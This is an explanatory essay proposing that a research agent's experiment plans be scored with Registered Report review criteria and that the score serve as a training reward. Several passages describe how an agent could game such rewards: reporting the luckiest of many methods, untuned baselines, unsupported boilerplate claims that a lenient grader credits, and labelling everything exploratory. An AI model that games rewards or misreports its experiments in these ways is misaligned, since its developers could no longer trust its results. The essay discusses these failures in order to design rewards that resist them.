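# Scoring an AI research agent's experiment plan before it runs: results-blind review criteria as training rewards

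## Background: results-blind review and the training of research agents

Results-blind review is the practice of judging a study on its question and methods without knowing its results. Its most developed form is the Registered Report, a format journals have used since 2013, in which reviewers assess the plan before the study begins and the journal commits to publishing the results whatever they are. A research agent is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that proposes experiments, writes the code for them, runs them and reports the results. At present, most of this work is in machine learning itself. Developers can train such agents with numerical rewards, and deciding what to reward resembles a journal's decision about what to publish. Reformers in psychology designed the Registered Report to stop authors from chasing favorable findings, and its review criteria might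 serve as a reward for agents. Developers already train models on checklists of criteria, but using results-blind review criteria to reward experiment plans is still largely a proposal.

### Why a reward for results goes wrong

An outcome reward rises with the measured result. An agent that proposes a new training method gets a higher reward if the method beats the baseline, the existing method used for comparison, by three points than if it beats it by one. A program can compute this reward without judgment, and fluent writing does not raise it. The reward is suitable when the goal is a better system and the measurement is sound. But it is a problem when the purpose of the experiment is to find out whether the method works, because even a well-designed experiment gets a low reward if the method fails.

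An outcome reward can favor trying many methods once over testing one method repeatedly, even when none of them works. For example, an agent might have a budget of ten pairs of training runs, each with one run of a new method and one of the baseline. Assume that none of the methods it can think of has any effect, and that accuracy varies with the seed (the number that fixes the randomness of a run) with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The difference within a pair then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the agent spends the whole budget on one method and averages the ten pairs, its expected gain is zero. If it tries ten methods once each and reports the best, its expected gain is about 2.2 points, because the largest of ten independent normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

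An agent can also raise its reward by using a weak baseline. The reward depends on the difference between the new method's score and the baseline's, so lowering the baseline by a point helps as much as improving the method by a point, and leaving the baseline untuned carries no penalty. A careful experiment that shows no effect gets no reward, so the agent does better to drop it and report another. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever behavior came before a high reward.

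Human researchers have long worked under a similar incentive. *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes how scientists learn early to keep their wishes from influencing results, but then hear from journals, funders and committees that success means clear, novel, positive findings. According to the paper, the strategic response is to run many small studies and report the most persuasive ones, which is the same strategy as trying ten methods once each. Some researchers also rewrite their hypotheses after seeing the data to make the findings look predicted.

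In *Frontiers of Information Access Experimentation for Research and Education*, Bauer, Carterette and colleagues (2023) report that many reviewers of work on search engines and recommender systems reject papers that contain insights if performance does not improve, and pay little attention to methodology when the results are impressive. They recommend results-blind review to address this problem among human authors. Applying it to agents is an argument by analogy, since agents face a similar incentive but may respond to it differently.

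### How a Registered Report works

Chambers and Tzavella trace results-blind review to the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, who suggested in 1966 that editors evaluate research on its procedures alone. A parapsychology journal ran an early version from 1976. The modern format began in 2012 with proposals at *Cortex* and *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, and by January 2023 more than 300 journals offered some variant of it.

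PCI Registered Reports' *Guide for Reviewers* describes the procedure in detail. PCI Registered Reports is a free, researcher-run platform that reviews studies across disciplines, and some journals have agreed to accept the studies it recommends without further review. At Stage 1, authors submit their research question, any hypotheses, their methods and their analysis plan, with pilot data if they have them. Reviewers consider whether the question is answerable, whether the design could answer it, and whether the description leaves room for undisclosed choices later. They also ask for revisions, so authors can add a missing control before running the study instead of learning about it when it is too late to fix.

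If the revised plan satisfies the reviewers, the platform grants in-principle acceptance. This commits the platform to recommending the final article whatever the results, provided the authors follow the approved protocol and draw conclusions that the evidence supports. The protocol then goes into a recognized repository, openly or under a temporary embargo.

The authors now run the study. If something unforeseen forces a change, they must consult the editor before data collection ends. The editor may allow a minor change, which the authors then disclose, but for a substantial one they must withdraw the paper and start again at Stage 1. At Stage 2 the authors submit the approved text with results and discussion added, and they may include unplanned analyses if they label them separately. The Stage 1 reviewers check whether the authors kept to the protocol and whether the conclusions follow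 from the data. They may not reopen the theory, the hypotheses or the methods, and the editor may not reject the paper because of a new concern about the method or because of the main results. The editor may still reject it if, for instance, the authors departed from their protocol, or a crucial quality check that they fixed in advance shows that the data cannot answer the question.

Results-blind venues disagree about whether reviewers should judge the importance of a research question. PCI Registered Reports excludes importance and novelty from its Stage 1 criteria, while the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* (JEPS), in *The Results-Blind Review Track*, asks reviewers to judge importance first. A program or a language model can check for a sampling plan far more easily than it can judge importance, so a reward modeled on PCI's criteria would be easier to build. However, it would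 also give full marks to a rigorous plan for a trivial experiment.

Preregistration covers only part of this procedure. Researchers deposit a time-stamped plan before they collect data, but nobody has to review the plan and no journal commits to anything. As JEPS explains, registration makes research more transparent, but it doesn't change how reviewers evaluate the research. In *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, Pick, Takola and colleagues find the evidence for preregistration's benefits mixed. Many registered plans are vague, and many authors depart from them without disclosing it. The only comparison they cite of preregistration alone found nearly equal shares of positive results in preregistered studies (69%) and others (68%), though their text mislabels these figures as null results.

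Reviewers can also judge a finished study with its results hidden. Bauer and colleagues want computing conferences or journals to try this approach first. Authors submit a complete manuscript and one that doesn't mention the results, and reviewers base their first decision on the manuscript without results. Researchers don't have to wait for a review before starting work. But Chambers and Tzavella point out that the review comes too late to improve the design, and that the authors, who have seen the results, may already have fitted their hypotheses and analyses to them. In Bauer and colleagues' scheme, reviewers also make a second recommendation after reading the results, so a disappointing outcome could still count against a paper unless the organizers write strict rules for changing the first decision.

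For an agent, plain preregistration would mean logging the plan and then rewarding the result as before. If the developer instead scored the method of a finished experiment with the results hidden, the agent may have picked that method after looking at ten runs. If the developer follows the order of a Registered Report and scores the plan before the first run, the result cannot affect the score, provided the agent has not already run the experiment in private. JEPS forbids authors to start before Stage 1 is over but must largely trust them to comply, whereas an agent's developer can withhold computing power until the plan has been scored.

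### Evidence from human researchers

The best-known evidence concerns how often authors find support for their hypotheses. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology articles, found by searching for the phrase "test the hypothesis". The first hypothesis in the article was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports. An earlier count, which Chambers and Tzavella summarize, covered 296 hypotheses in 127 Registered Reports from several fields and found null results for about 60% of them, but had no control sample.

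The 96% figure is suspicious even without a comparison. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. If every hypothesis tested were true, the share of positive results would equal the studies' average power, and false hypotheses would lower that share. Without selective reporting, a 96% rate would therefore require average power of at least about 96% and hypotheses that are almost always true. The coders counted partial support as support, which relaxes these requirements somewhat, but selective reporting is still the more plausible explanation for much of the ordinary rate.

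It is unclear how much of the 52-point gap comes from the review format. Chambers and Tzavella note that authors may bring riskier hypotheses to the format because they know the journal will publish them whatever the results, and that the format may attract authors who were already careful about reporting. The Registered Reports also differ in subject from a random sample of ordinary articles. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, addressed some of these differences by matching each of 170 Registered Reports to two ordinary papers. Among the 381 papers with identifiable hypotheses, the Registered Reports again had lower rates of support. Matching does not control for how authors chose which of their studies to submit in each format.

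Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) studied quality instead. They recruited 353 researchers to review 29 published Registered Reports from psychology and neuroscience and 57 comparison papers. The Center for Open Science, which led the work, says in its summary, *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), that half of the comparison papers came from the same lead authors as the Registered Reports, and the other half covered similar topics in the same journals at around the same time. Each reviewer read one Registered Report and one matched paper in random order. Reviewers rated eight criteria after reading the introduction, preliminary evidence and methods, but before seeing any results. They then rated seven more on the results and discussion, and a final four after reading the title and abstract.

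The Registered Reports scored higher on average on all 19 criteria. The differences were substantial for methodological rigor, analytical rigor and overall quality. The difference in the novelty of the question was small, and uncertain enough that either side could have a slight advantage. The first eight ratings are the closest human counterpart to scoring an experiment plan, because reviewers gave them without knowing the study's results.

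O'Mahony notes that, despite the blinding, most reviewers correctly identified whether a paper was a Registered Report, so their opinion of the format could have influenced their scores. However, Chambers and Tzavella report that Registered Reports kept their advantage among reviewers who called themselves neutral or skeptical about the format.

Half of the comparisons are between papers by the same lead author, which removes stable differences between people, such as general carefulness, but not differences between projects. An author with a sharp question and a settled method has good reason to choose a Registered Report, and to choose an ordinary submission for a more exploratory project. Errington, one of the lead authors, acknowledged that studies were not randomly assigned to the format. Nosek's *NSF Science of Science Proposal* (2022) proposed a randomized trial to settle the question.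 A scoping review presented at a psychology conference in June 2026, SIPS's *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), still described the evidence as limited and cautioned that the benefits may depend on how well the review process works.

All 29 Registered Reports had passed Stage 1, so the ratings don't show whether their higher quality came from reviewers rejecting weak plans or from reviewers telling authors how to fix them. A numerical reward reproduces the selection but not the advice. If the advice accounted for most of the higher quality, a reward built on the same criteria would achieve less than the journals did.

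### Reinforcement learning and rubric rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task, without anyone having to supply a correct answer. The model being trained is called the policy. Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software samples from these probabilities. Some of a research agent's tokens form commands, and the software runs these and adds their output to the text. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, which may be as short as a written plan or as long as a full experiment with its report. The reward is a number assigned to that rollout. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in well-rewarded rollouts more probable and those in poorly rewarded ones less probable.

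The algorithm needs some standard for what counts as well rewarded. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, takes the standard from the policy's own attempts. For each task the policy produces a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, and each rollout i receives an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

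A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens in its rollout, and a negative one lowers it. The algorithm limits how far a single update can move these probabilities and usually adds a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Four plans for the same experiment might receive rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.28, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If all four plans receive the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Rewards of 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48 give the same advantages as the first set, because dividing by the standard deviation scales up small differences. If those small differences are scoring errors, the policy learns from them just as strongly.

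An outcome reward does lasting damage in training because it reinforces habits that make lucky results more likely, such as running one seed and trying many variants. When an agent tests four useless methods in four rollouts, only seed noise separates their scores, and GRPO reinforces the luckiest. The luck of any particular method averages out over many tasks, but these habits raise the reward again and again.

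A rubric reward replaces the measured result with a list of criteria. Each rubric item j has a weight w_j, and a grader, which can be a program or another language model, decides whether the plan meets the item (s_j = 1) or does not (s_j = 0). The reward is the weighted fraction of items met:

R = Σ w_j s_j / Σ w_j

Suppose a short rubric gives weight 1 to stating the number of seeds, weight 2 to tuning the baseline with the same effort as the new method, and weight 2 to saying in advance which result would count against the hypothesis. A plan that meets the first and third criteria but not the second scores 3/5, or 0.6. A journal reviewer might well reject that plan, since an untuned baseline can make the whole comparison meaningless. The weighted fraction lets a plan make up for failing one criterion by meeting others, unless the designer adds a gate, a condition that sets the reward to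 zero if the plan fails it.

### One decision against thousands of attempts

A journal reviewer helps to make one decision about one plan. An author may submit a few such plans in a career and learns slowly and vaguely what reviewers like. Journals had published a total of 483 completed Registered Reports when Chambers and Tzavella wrote their review. A modest training run of 500 updates, each on 64 tasks with eight rollouts per task, would require scoring 256,000 plans.

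At that scale, training can make a rare grader mistake common. Suppose that 1% of the policy's plans contain a sentence such as "the number of seeds follows from a power analysis", with no analysis behind it, and that the grader credits the item anyway. In a group of eight rollouts, the chance that at least one contains the sentence is about 8%, so it appears in about five of the 64 tasks in the first update. Other things equal, those plans score above their group average, so the sentence becomes more probable and appears more often in the next batch. This is reward hacking, in which the reward rises without an improvement in the quality it was meant to measure. A human author might get the same sentence past a tired reviewer once, but would learn little from it.

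In-principle acceptance also commits the author to carrying out the plan. An author who promises a thousand participants at Stage 1 has to recruit them or risk losing the publication, which keeps plans realistic. An agent that earns its whole reward from the plan can propose fifty seeds for every condition and a dozen ablations (runs that remove one component to see what it contributes) without ever having to run them. Training gives the agent no reason to propose only what it can carry out unless a later reward depends on what it runs and reports.

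## Turning review criteria into items that can be scored

PCI Registered Reports judges a Stage 1 plan on five criteria. Reviewers ask whether the research question is valid (1A), whether any hypotheses are coherent (1B) and whether the methods are sound and feasible (1C). They also ask whether the plan is detailed enough that others could repeat the study and the authors have no hidden choices left (1D). The last criterion (1E) concerns outcome-neutral checks, which show whether the experiment could answer its question, regardless of whether the hypothesis is true. These criteria are broad because expert reviewers apply them to every field from physics to the humanities, but a grader needs narrower items.

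Suppose a research agent has to test whether a training penalty makes a language model less sycophantic, or less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. The penalty is a term in the training objective that counts against the model when it endorses a user's mistaken claim. Without it, the model endorses such claims 30% of the time. The smallest effect of interest is a reduction of 3 percentage points, the standard deviation across seeds is 2 points, and the budget is 30 training runs.

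The table below proposes one way to turn PCI's five criteria into items for an experiment of this kind. Nobody has tested the items as a set.

| Criterion | A program can compute | A grader must judge | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: valid question | Whether the named model, data and measure exist | Whether the question follows from a theory, an application or earlier evidence, and whether an experiment could answer it | The experiment stays within the developer's ethical and safety rules |
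| 1B: coherent hypotheses, if any | Whether the agent gives a direction and a smallest effect of interest | Whether the stated reasons make the hypothesis plausible | None |
| 1C: sound and feasible methods | Statistical power; total number of training runs | Whether the conditions differ only in the penalty, and whether the controls rule out other explanations | The runs fit the budget |
| 1D: enough detail | Whether every field has an entry, and whether exactly one reading applies to each possible result | Whether another team could repeat the experiment without asking questions | The agent has locked the plan before the first run |
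| 1E: outcome-neutral checks | Whether each check has a numerical pass mark | Whether the checks would expose the likeliest reasons for an uninformative result | None before the run |

Criterion 1E is probably the least familiar in machine learning. PCI's model example is a 1993 study that used the Galileo spacecraft to look for signs of life on Earth. Earth served as a positive control, a case where the answer is known to be yes, so failing to find life would have shown that the method wasn't sensitive enough. For the sycophancy experiment, the agent could instruct the ordinary model to agree with users and check that the measured rate of sycophancy goes up. If it doesn't, the test questions cannot detect a change in sycophancy, and a null result would be little evidence that the penalty has no effect.

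### Computed items, judged items and gates

A program gives the same plan the same score every time, however persuasive the writing. It can recalculate power from the number of runs, the seed variation and the effect size. The developer must choose the sources of these inputs carefully. An agent that supplies its own estimate of the seed variation, for example, can write 1 point instead of 2 and appear to need far fewer runs. That estimate should come from the task description or from logged pilot runs.

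Computed items also miss errors that leave the form of an experiment intact. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a study in which models received the wrong program to audit for 384 readings. The automated checks correctly confirmed that the code was identical across conditions, but every condition contained the same wrong program.

Scoring other items requires an understanding of the subject. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that the right controls depend on an experiment's causal structure and can't be identified from the statistical form of the data alone. In the sycophancy experiment, the penalty might teach the model to contradict everyone, including users who are right. Measured sycophancy would fall, but the model would be no more truthful. A program can confirm that the agent has entered a control, but a grader has to decide whether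 the control addresses this problem.

The wording of a judged item affects how strictly graders apply it. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) trained a model on rubrics extracted from papers. Human experts who graded plans for the paper tended to credit an item even when the plan addressed it imperfectly. A general item such as "The plan includes suitable controls" is easy to grade this leniently. A specific one, such as "The agent measures how often the model contradicts users who are right", is harder to grade leniently but applies to only one experiment, so someone has to write such items for every task.

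Developers already add different kinds of scores together. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, bases half of the reward on rubric items judged by a language model and the rest on separate scores for format (0.2), citation quality (0.2) and use of search (0.1). In a sum like this, good formatting can make up for weak content unless the developer adds a gate.

Gates are safest when a program can check them. For *SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on a year of experiments they cannot undo, the researchers froze their own sample size, statistical tests, prompts and code in advance. The software would not start the formal run unless all 167 files matched their stored hashes, which are short codes that change whenever a file changes. Developers could lock a research agent's plans in the same way. This only proves that the plan has not changed, so a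 bad plan would still pass.

A badly chosen gate can reject a sound experiment. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (Panossian, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in two stages, each with 13 validity gates. In the second stage, one gate failed because three steps had to be rerun after a local timeout, and the software automatically marked the stage as invalid. Panossian kept the results because every check on the data had passed, but a training reward tied to the automatic label would have been zero.

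Gates can also slow learning, because a GRPO group in which every plan fails provides no training signal. So it makes sense to reserve gates for failures that would make a plan worthless or unacceptable, such as exceeding the budget, and to give ordinary weights to everything else.

### A fixed form for the plan

A program can only compute an item if it knows where in the plan to look, so the agent needs to write every plan on the same form. PCI Registered Reports has a study design template, which is mandatory for full Stage 1 manuscripts that test hypotheses with quantitative data. Authors begin each row with a research question in one sentence. They then enter:

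- the hypothesis, in terms of specific variables rather than concepts
- the sampling plan
- the analysis that would confirm or disconfirm the hypothesis
- the reasons for choosing the sensitivity of that test
- the interpretation of each possible outcome
- the theory that the outcomes could show to be wrong

The row format exposes parts of a plan that are sound on their own but do not fit together. An agent might calculate its sample size for a change in sycophancy, analyze a general honesty score, and count an improvement in either as a success. A grader who scored the sample size and the analysis as separate items could give both full marks, but seeing them side by side shows the grader that they concern different variables. The column for interpretations also stops the agent from deciding after the run that a null result was a promising trend.

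*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for behavioral experiments in which language models replace human participants. Researchers enter the exact model version, the sampling settings, the limits on tokens and retries, and the full text of every prompt. They state how they will treat refusals and malformed answers. If another language model scores the answers, they specify its version and prompt. They disclose how many prompts and models they tried during pilot testing, and they confirm that data collection has not begun.

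Vaccaro shows why this detail matters by testing models for anchoring, the tendency of a number seen earlier to pull later estimates toward it. The test combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 versions of the experiment. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could defend any of these versions and report only the one that gave the desired answer.

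PCI's template has no separate columns for prompts or model versions, so authors would describe these in their methods section. Vaccaro's template covers these settings in detail. For interpretation, it uses a decision rule, such as a significance threshold or a minimum effect size, whereas PCI asks authors to interpret every outcome. A form for research agents could combine the two templates. For experiments that train models, it would also need fields for the training data, the range of settings the agent may try, and the rule for choosing which saved version of the model to test. The developer could fill in the pilot history from the agent's logs, so it would not depend on the agent's honesty.

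Even with a form, people often don't commit to a specific plan. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) watched six PhD students fill in a preregistration form before training a model to predict depression in teenagers. A few didn't realize they had to give an exact plan and listed options they might try. One wanted to register two formulations of the problem and choose later, and several needed reminders to commit to their variables or data transformations. A scoring item that checks whether a field is complete should therefore require a single value or a rule for choosing one.

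### Testing an item for results-blindness

An item belongs in the plan-stage reward only if a grader can score it with the results hidden. A grader can score "The agent has named a result that would count against the hypothesis" this way, but would need the results to score "The penalty reduced sycophancy" or "The conclusions follow from the data." The last of these is a good criterion, but it should go into the execution-stage reward. PCI also leaves it for Stage 2.

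Some flawed items are harder to spot. For example, a grader can only guess before the run whether the agent has chosen an effective penalty strength. The developer can instead ask whether the agent will choose the strength by a rule fixed in advance.

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, by Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), shows that scoring depends on what information the grader has, as well as on how the items are worded. They trained an agent to reproduce figures from published papers. The model that wrote the rubrics did not have access to the original figure, but the grader that applied them did. Giving the grader the figure is reasonable for judging a finished replication, but a grader scoring a plan would have to work without it, as the rubric writer did.

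Keeping the results out of the grader's prompt may not be enough. If the plan closely follows a published experiment, the grading model's training data may have included the outcome, and the model may favor a design because it succeeded. PCI Registered Reports has a similar problem with authors who want to analyze existing data. It assigns their studies one of six levels of bias control, from Level 6, where the data for the planned analysis do not exist yet, down to Level 1, where the authors have already observed the key variables and can only certify that they have not run the planned analysis. Studies at the two lowest levels usually need extra safeguards, such as a blinded analyst or a stricter statistical threshold, and PCI will not consider a study if the authors already know the outcome. By analogy, an experiment with new training runs starts near the top of this scale, while a new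 analysis of public benchmark scores starts lower.

Developers could test whether the grader ignores results by attaching invented results to two copies of the same plan, favorable in one and unfavorable in the other, and scoring both. If an item's score consistently changes with the results, the grader's scoring of that item is not results-blind.

### A vague plan and a precise one

The next table gives two plans for the sycophancy experiment. Both concern the same question and could lead to the same training code.

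| Field | Vague plan | Precise plan |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does a sycophancy penalty make the model less sycophantic? | Does the penalty lower the rate at which the model endorses users' mistaken claims? |
| Hypothesis | The penalty will substantially improve honesty | The penalty lowers the rate from 30%; 3 points is the smallest reduction of interest |
| Sample | Several seeds per condition, with tuning as needed | 12 runs with the penalty and 12 without, plus 3 tuning runs per condition on separate questions |
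| Measure | Standard sycophancy benchmarks | Endorsement rate on 1,000 fixed questions at the end of training, scored by a named model with a fixed prompt |
| Analysis | Appropriate significance tests | 95% confidence interval for the reduction in the mean rate, with each training run as one observation |
| Sensitivity | No entry | About 94% power for a 3-point reduction, given a seed standard deviation of 2 points |
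| Interpretation | A significant gain confirms the method; otherwise, more tuning may help | Four readings, set out below |
| Claim at risk | No entry | This penalty produces a useful reduction in this model |
| Outcome-neutral checks | Make sure that training went well | The rate without the penalty is between 20% and 40%; telling the ordinary model to agree with users raises it by at least 10 points |
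| Attachments | None | Model version, data, prompts, training code, tuning ranges and exclusion rules |

The precise plan has a reading for every position of the confidence interval:

- If the whole interval is above zero, the penalty lowers sycophancy, though by too little to matter if the interval also stays below 3 points.
- If the interval includes zero and stays below 3 points, any reduction is too small to matter.
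- If it includes both zero and 3 points, the experiment is inconclusive.
- If the whole interval is below zero, the penalty increases sycophancy.

A program can check that these readings cover every case without overlapping. The vague plan has no reading that counts against the method, because the agent can always respond to a failure with more tuning.

A short rubric for this experiment might give each computed item a weight of 1 and each judged item a weight of 2:

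| Item | Kind | Weight | Vague | Precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs in each condition | Computed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| At least 90% power for a 3-point reduction | Computed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One primary measure and one analysis | Computed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exactly one reading for each possible result | Computed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A question that an experiment could answer | Judged | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A hypothesis about measured variables | Judged | 2 | 0 | 1 |
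| Equal tuning of both conditions | Judged | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Enough detail for another team to repeat the work | Judged | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| A check that would expose an insensitive test | Judged | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| A control for the main rival explanation | Judged | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 16. The precise plan scores 14/16, or 0.875, and the vague plan scores 2/16, or 0.125. With a budget gate, the vague plan's reward drops to zero, because a program cannot check whether "several seeds" fit into 30 runs. The precise plan uses exactly 30 runs. These scores are illustrative, and a lenient grader might credit the vague plan with several more items.

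The precise plan loses points only for the missing control. Without it, the agent would not find out whether the model had started to contradict users who are right, so the experiment could count as a success even if the model had merely become disagreeable. A human reviewer would probably insist on the control before accepting the plan, but the agent gets a high reward and no indication of what is missing.

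### Is machine learning too exploratory?

A common objection is that machine learning researchers often don't have a hypothesis at the start. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents a dialogue between a supporter and a skeptic of peer-reviewed preregistration in natural language processing (NLP). The skeptic cites a study of a multilingual language model that found, among other things, that knowledge transferred best between languages with similar structure, and doubts that the researchers could have known in advance which properties of the languages would matter. The skeptic also argues that if preregistered work gained prestige, supervisors would steer students away from such projects. The supporter replies that researchers don't have to register exploratory work, and can relabel their work as exploratory if their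 plans change.

Registered Reports also leave more room for exploration than this objection implies. PCI Registered Reports does not require a hypothesis, so an agent could propose to estimate how sycophancy varies with the strength of the penalty, and a grader could assess whether the planned runs would make the estimate precise enough. PCI also allows incremental registration, in which authors add a new study to an approved one and the editor tries to speed up the review. This suits an unexpected finding that needs a follow-up. Vaccaro allows staged plans with rules for what to change after a pilot, such as using harder test items if accuracy exceeds 90%. Hofman and colleagues split their form in two, so researchers define the problem before training and record the final model before testing.

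A reward could allow for exploration in a similar way. The agent would label some of its runs as exploratory, state the range it will search and commit to reporting everything it tries. It would then submit a new plan to test whatever looked promising. The developer would have to keep exploratory plans from earning the same reward for less work, because otherwise the policy would learn to label everything exploratory to avoid the stricter items.

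Søgaard and colleagues also argue that false positives in NLP usually do little harm, because experiments are quick and others can soon correct mistakes. They would limit preregistration to confirmatory research where errors have serious consequences, such as work on medical decision support. Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion, because quick experiments let researchers easily try many versions until one works. Vaccaro's argument seems stronger for research agents. An agent that tests 1,000 useless methods at the usual 5% significance level will produce about 50 false positives, and finding them takes time and computing power.

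Two of the skeptic's other points are harder to answer. Researchers can show that a method helps by finding one setting in which it works, but they would have to try every reasonable implementation to show that it does not help in general. The precise plan avoids this problem by limiting its claim to one penalty in one model. A null result is then informative, but other researchers learn less from it.

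The skeptic also worries that researchers who have to commit in advance will choose safe hypotheses. Rewarding plans before they run could make this worse, because an agent that picks its own questions will get higher rewards for questions that are easy to design good experiments for. PCI's criteria don't prevent this, since they exclude importance and novelty. The developer would have to assign the questions, as in the sycophancy example, or score their value separately.

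### Systems closest to this proposal

Four searches of the preprint server arXiv found no system trained directly on Registered Report criteria. The searches did not cover the wider web or companies' unpublished work, so such a system may exist.

The nearest match is Wang, Lu and colleagues' *PaperGym* (2026), which trains language models to write research plans. For each task, a language model writes ten criteria about the method and experimental design, using a summary of a published paper that omits the numerical results. Only 3.7% of the criteria can be inferred from the question alone, compared with 11.9% to 34.1% in earlier datasets, so a model gains less by paraphrasing the question. A separate set of general criteria, with a weight of 0.3, covers completeness, specificity, soundness, efficiency and ethics. These general criteria overlap with 1C and 1D. But most of the reward depends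 on criteria specific to one paper, so a plan with adequate power and clear interpretations can lose points for differing from the original study.

Other projects cover parts of the proposal. Falck and colleagues trained an agent with rewards for sound experiments and scientific integrity, but it earns those rewards only after running the experiments. In *Kurate*, Vowels and Cummins (2026) use language models to score 4,347 papers on eight dimensions, including statistical power and whether the researchers specified their analysis in advance. Those papers are finished studies, mostly randomized trials, and the scores are not training rewards. *Towards an OSF-based Registered Report Template for Software Engineering Controlled Experiments* (2026) adapts the registered report format to software engineering, but for human researchers.

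The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds that current AI research systems usually check whether a hypothesis is specific and whether an experiment finishes, but rarely check whether the comparison is fair. According to the survey, the steps they most often omit are power analysis, preregistration of the main comparison, and disclosure of every test attempted. A program could check a plan for the first two, but it would need the agent's run logs to check the third.

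## Seeds and statistical power

If an agent repeats the sycophancy experiment and changes only the seed, it will measure a slightly different endorsement rate. The penalty has to lower the rate by enough to distinguish its effect from this variation. A program can use the standard deviation between runs and the smallest effect of interest to calculate how many runs the experiment needs.

### Sources of chance variation

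The seed usually sets the initial values of the parameters being trained (the initialization) and the order of the training examples. Splitting the data differently into training and test sets, or choosing different test questions, would also change the result. Language models add more variation because they can answer the same question differently each time.

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured several of these sources on five tasks, including image classification and language understanding. For each source, they trained a model 200 times, varying only that source. Resampling the data changed the scores most. Initialization generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as the order of the examples or the random choices made while tuning the settings. Researchers who change only the initialization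 therefore see a small part of the variation.

More runs also help less when the runs share something. If k runs each have variance V and an average correlation ρ, because they use the same tuned settings for example, the variance of their mean is:

V/k + (k − 1)ρV/k

The first term shrinks toward zero as k grows, but the second approaches ρV. With ρ = 0.5, even a thousand runs are no more precise than two independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues found a similar limit in practice. Even on the task where it helped most, changing only the initialization never did better than two fully independent repetitions. Changing everything except the tuning was equivalent to between 2 and 100 independent repetitions, depending on the task, with no extra computation.

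A small test set causes the same problem. Every run uses the same questions, so extra seeds give a more precise score on those questions but no information about others. Suppose the penalty's effect varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 100 questions, the choice of questions alone contributes a standard error of 20/√100 = 2 points. The 95% confidence interval then extends about 4 points either way, however many seeds the agent runs, so the experiment cannot reliably distinguish a 3-point reduction from none.

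With 1,000 questions, this error falls to 0.6 points. The precise plan has 94% power for a claim about its own 1,000 questions, but under the same assumption its power for a claim about new questions would be roughly 80%.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the variation in a model's answers prediction noise and the variation from the choice of questions data noise. Repeating a test on the same questions measures only prediction noise. If two models each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, and a researcher treats their scores as independent, a difference must reach 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Comparing the models question by question and averaging several answers to each question reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. Wang finds that prediction noise usually exceeds the data noise left after such a comparison, so sampling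 more answers is often an easy way to gain power. However, all of the data come from tests with correct answers, and the pattern may differ for tests of behavior such as sycophancy.

### The number of runs

Researchers call each condition in a comparison an arm. The usual formula for the number of runs per arm is:

n = 2(z_α/2 + z_β)² σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the smallest effect of interest. The false positive rate is α, and β is the chance of missing a real effect of size δ, so power is 1 − β. The z values come from the normal distribution and are 1.96 for a two-sided 5% false positive rate and 0.84 for 80% power. The factor of 2 accounts for variation in both arms. Because δ is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many runs.

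In the sycophancy experiment, σ is 2 points and δ is 3 points:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / 3² ≈ 7

This slightly understates the requirement, because the formula treats σ as known, while the agent has to estimate it from the same few runs. The standard t-test accounts for this by requiring a larger difference. A common correction adds z_α/2²/4, or about one run, which gives 8 runs per arm. An exact calculation puts the power of 8 runs at 79.6%, so a strict 80% threshold requires 9. The precise plan has 12, which gives it 94% power.

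Many experiments use three runs per arm. Here, that would give about 29% power, so the agent would miss a real 3-point reduction more than two times out of three. Solving the formula for δ gives 4.6 points as the smallest effect that three runs per arm could detect with 80% power, but the approximation is poor for so few runs. A scoring program should therefore use the t-test calculation, which gives about 6.1 points.

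Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With three runs per arm and an observed standard deviation of 2 points, only a difference above about 4.5 points is significant. If the true reduction is 3 points, an agent that gets a significant result will usually overstate the effect by half or more.

### Measured variation in recent work

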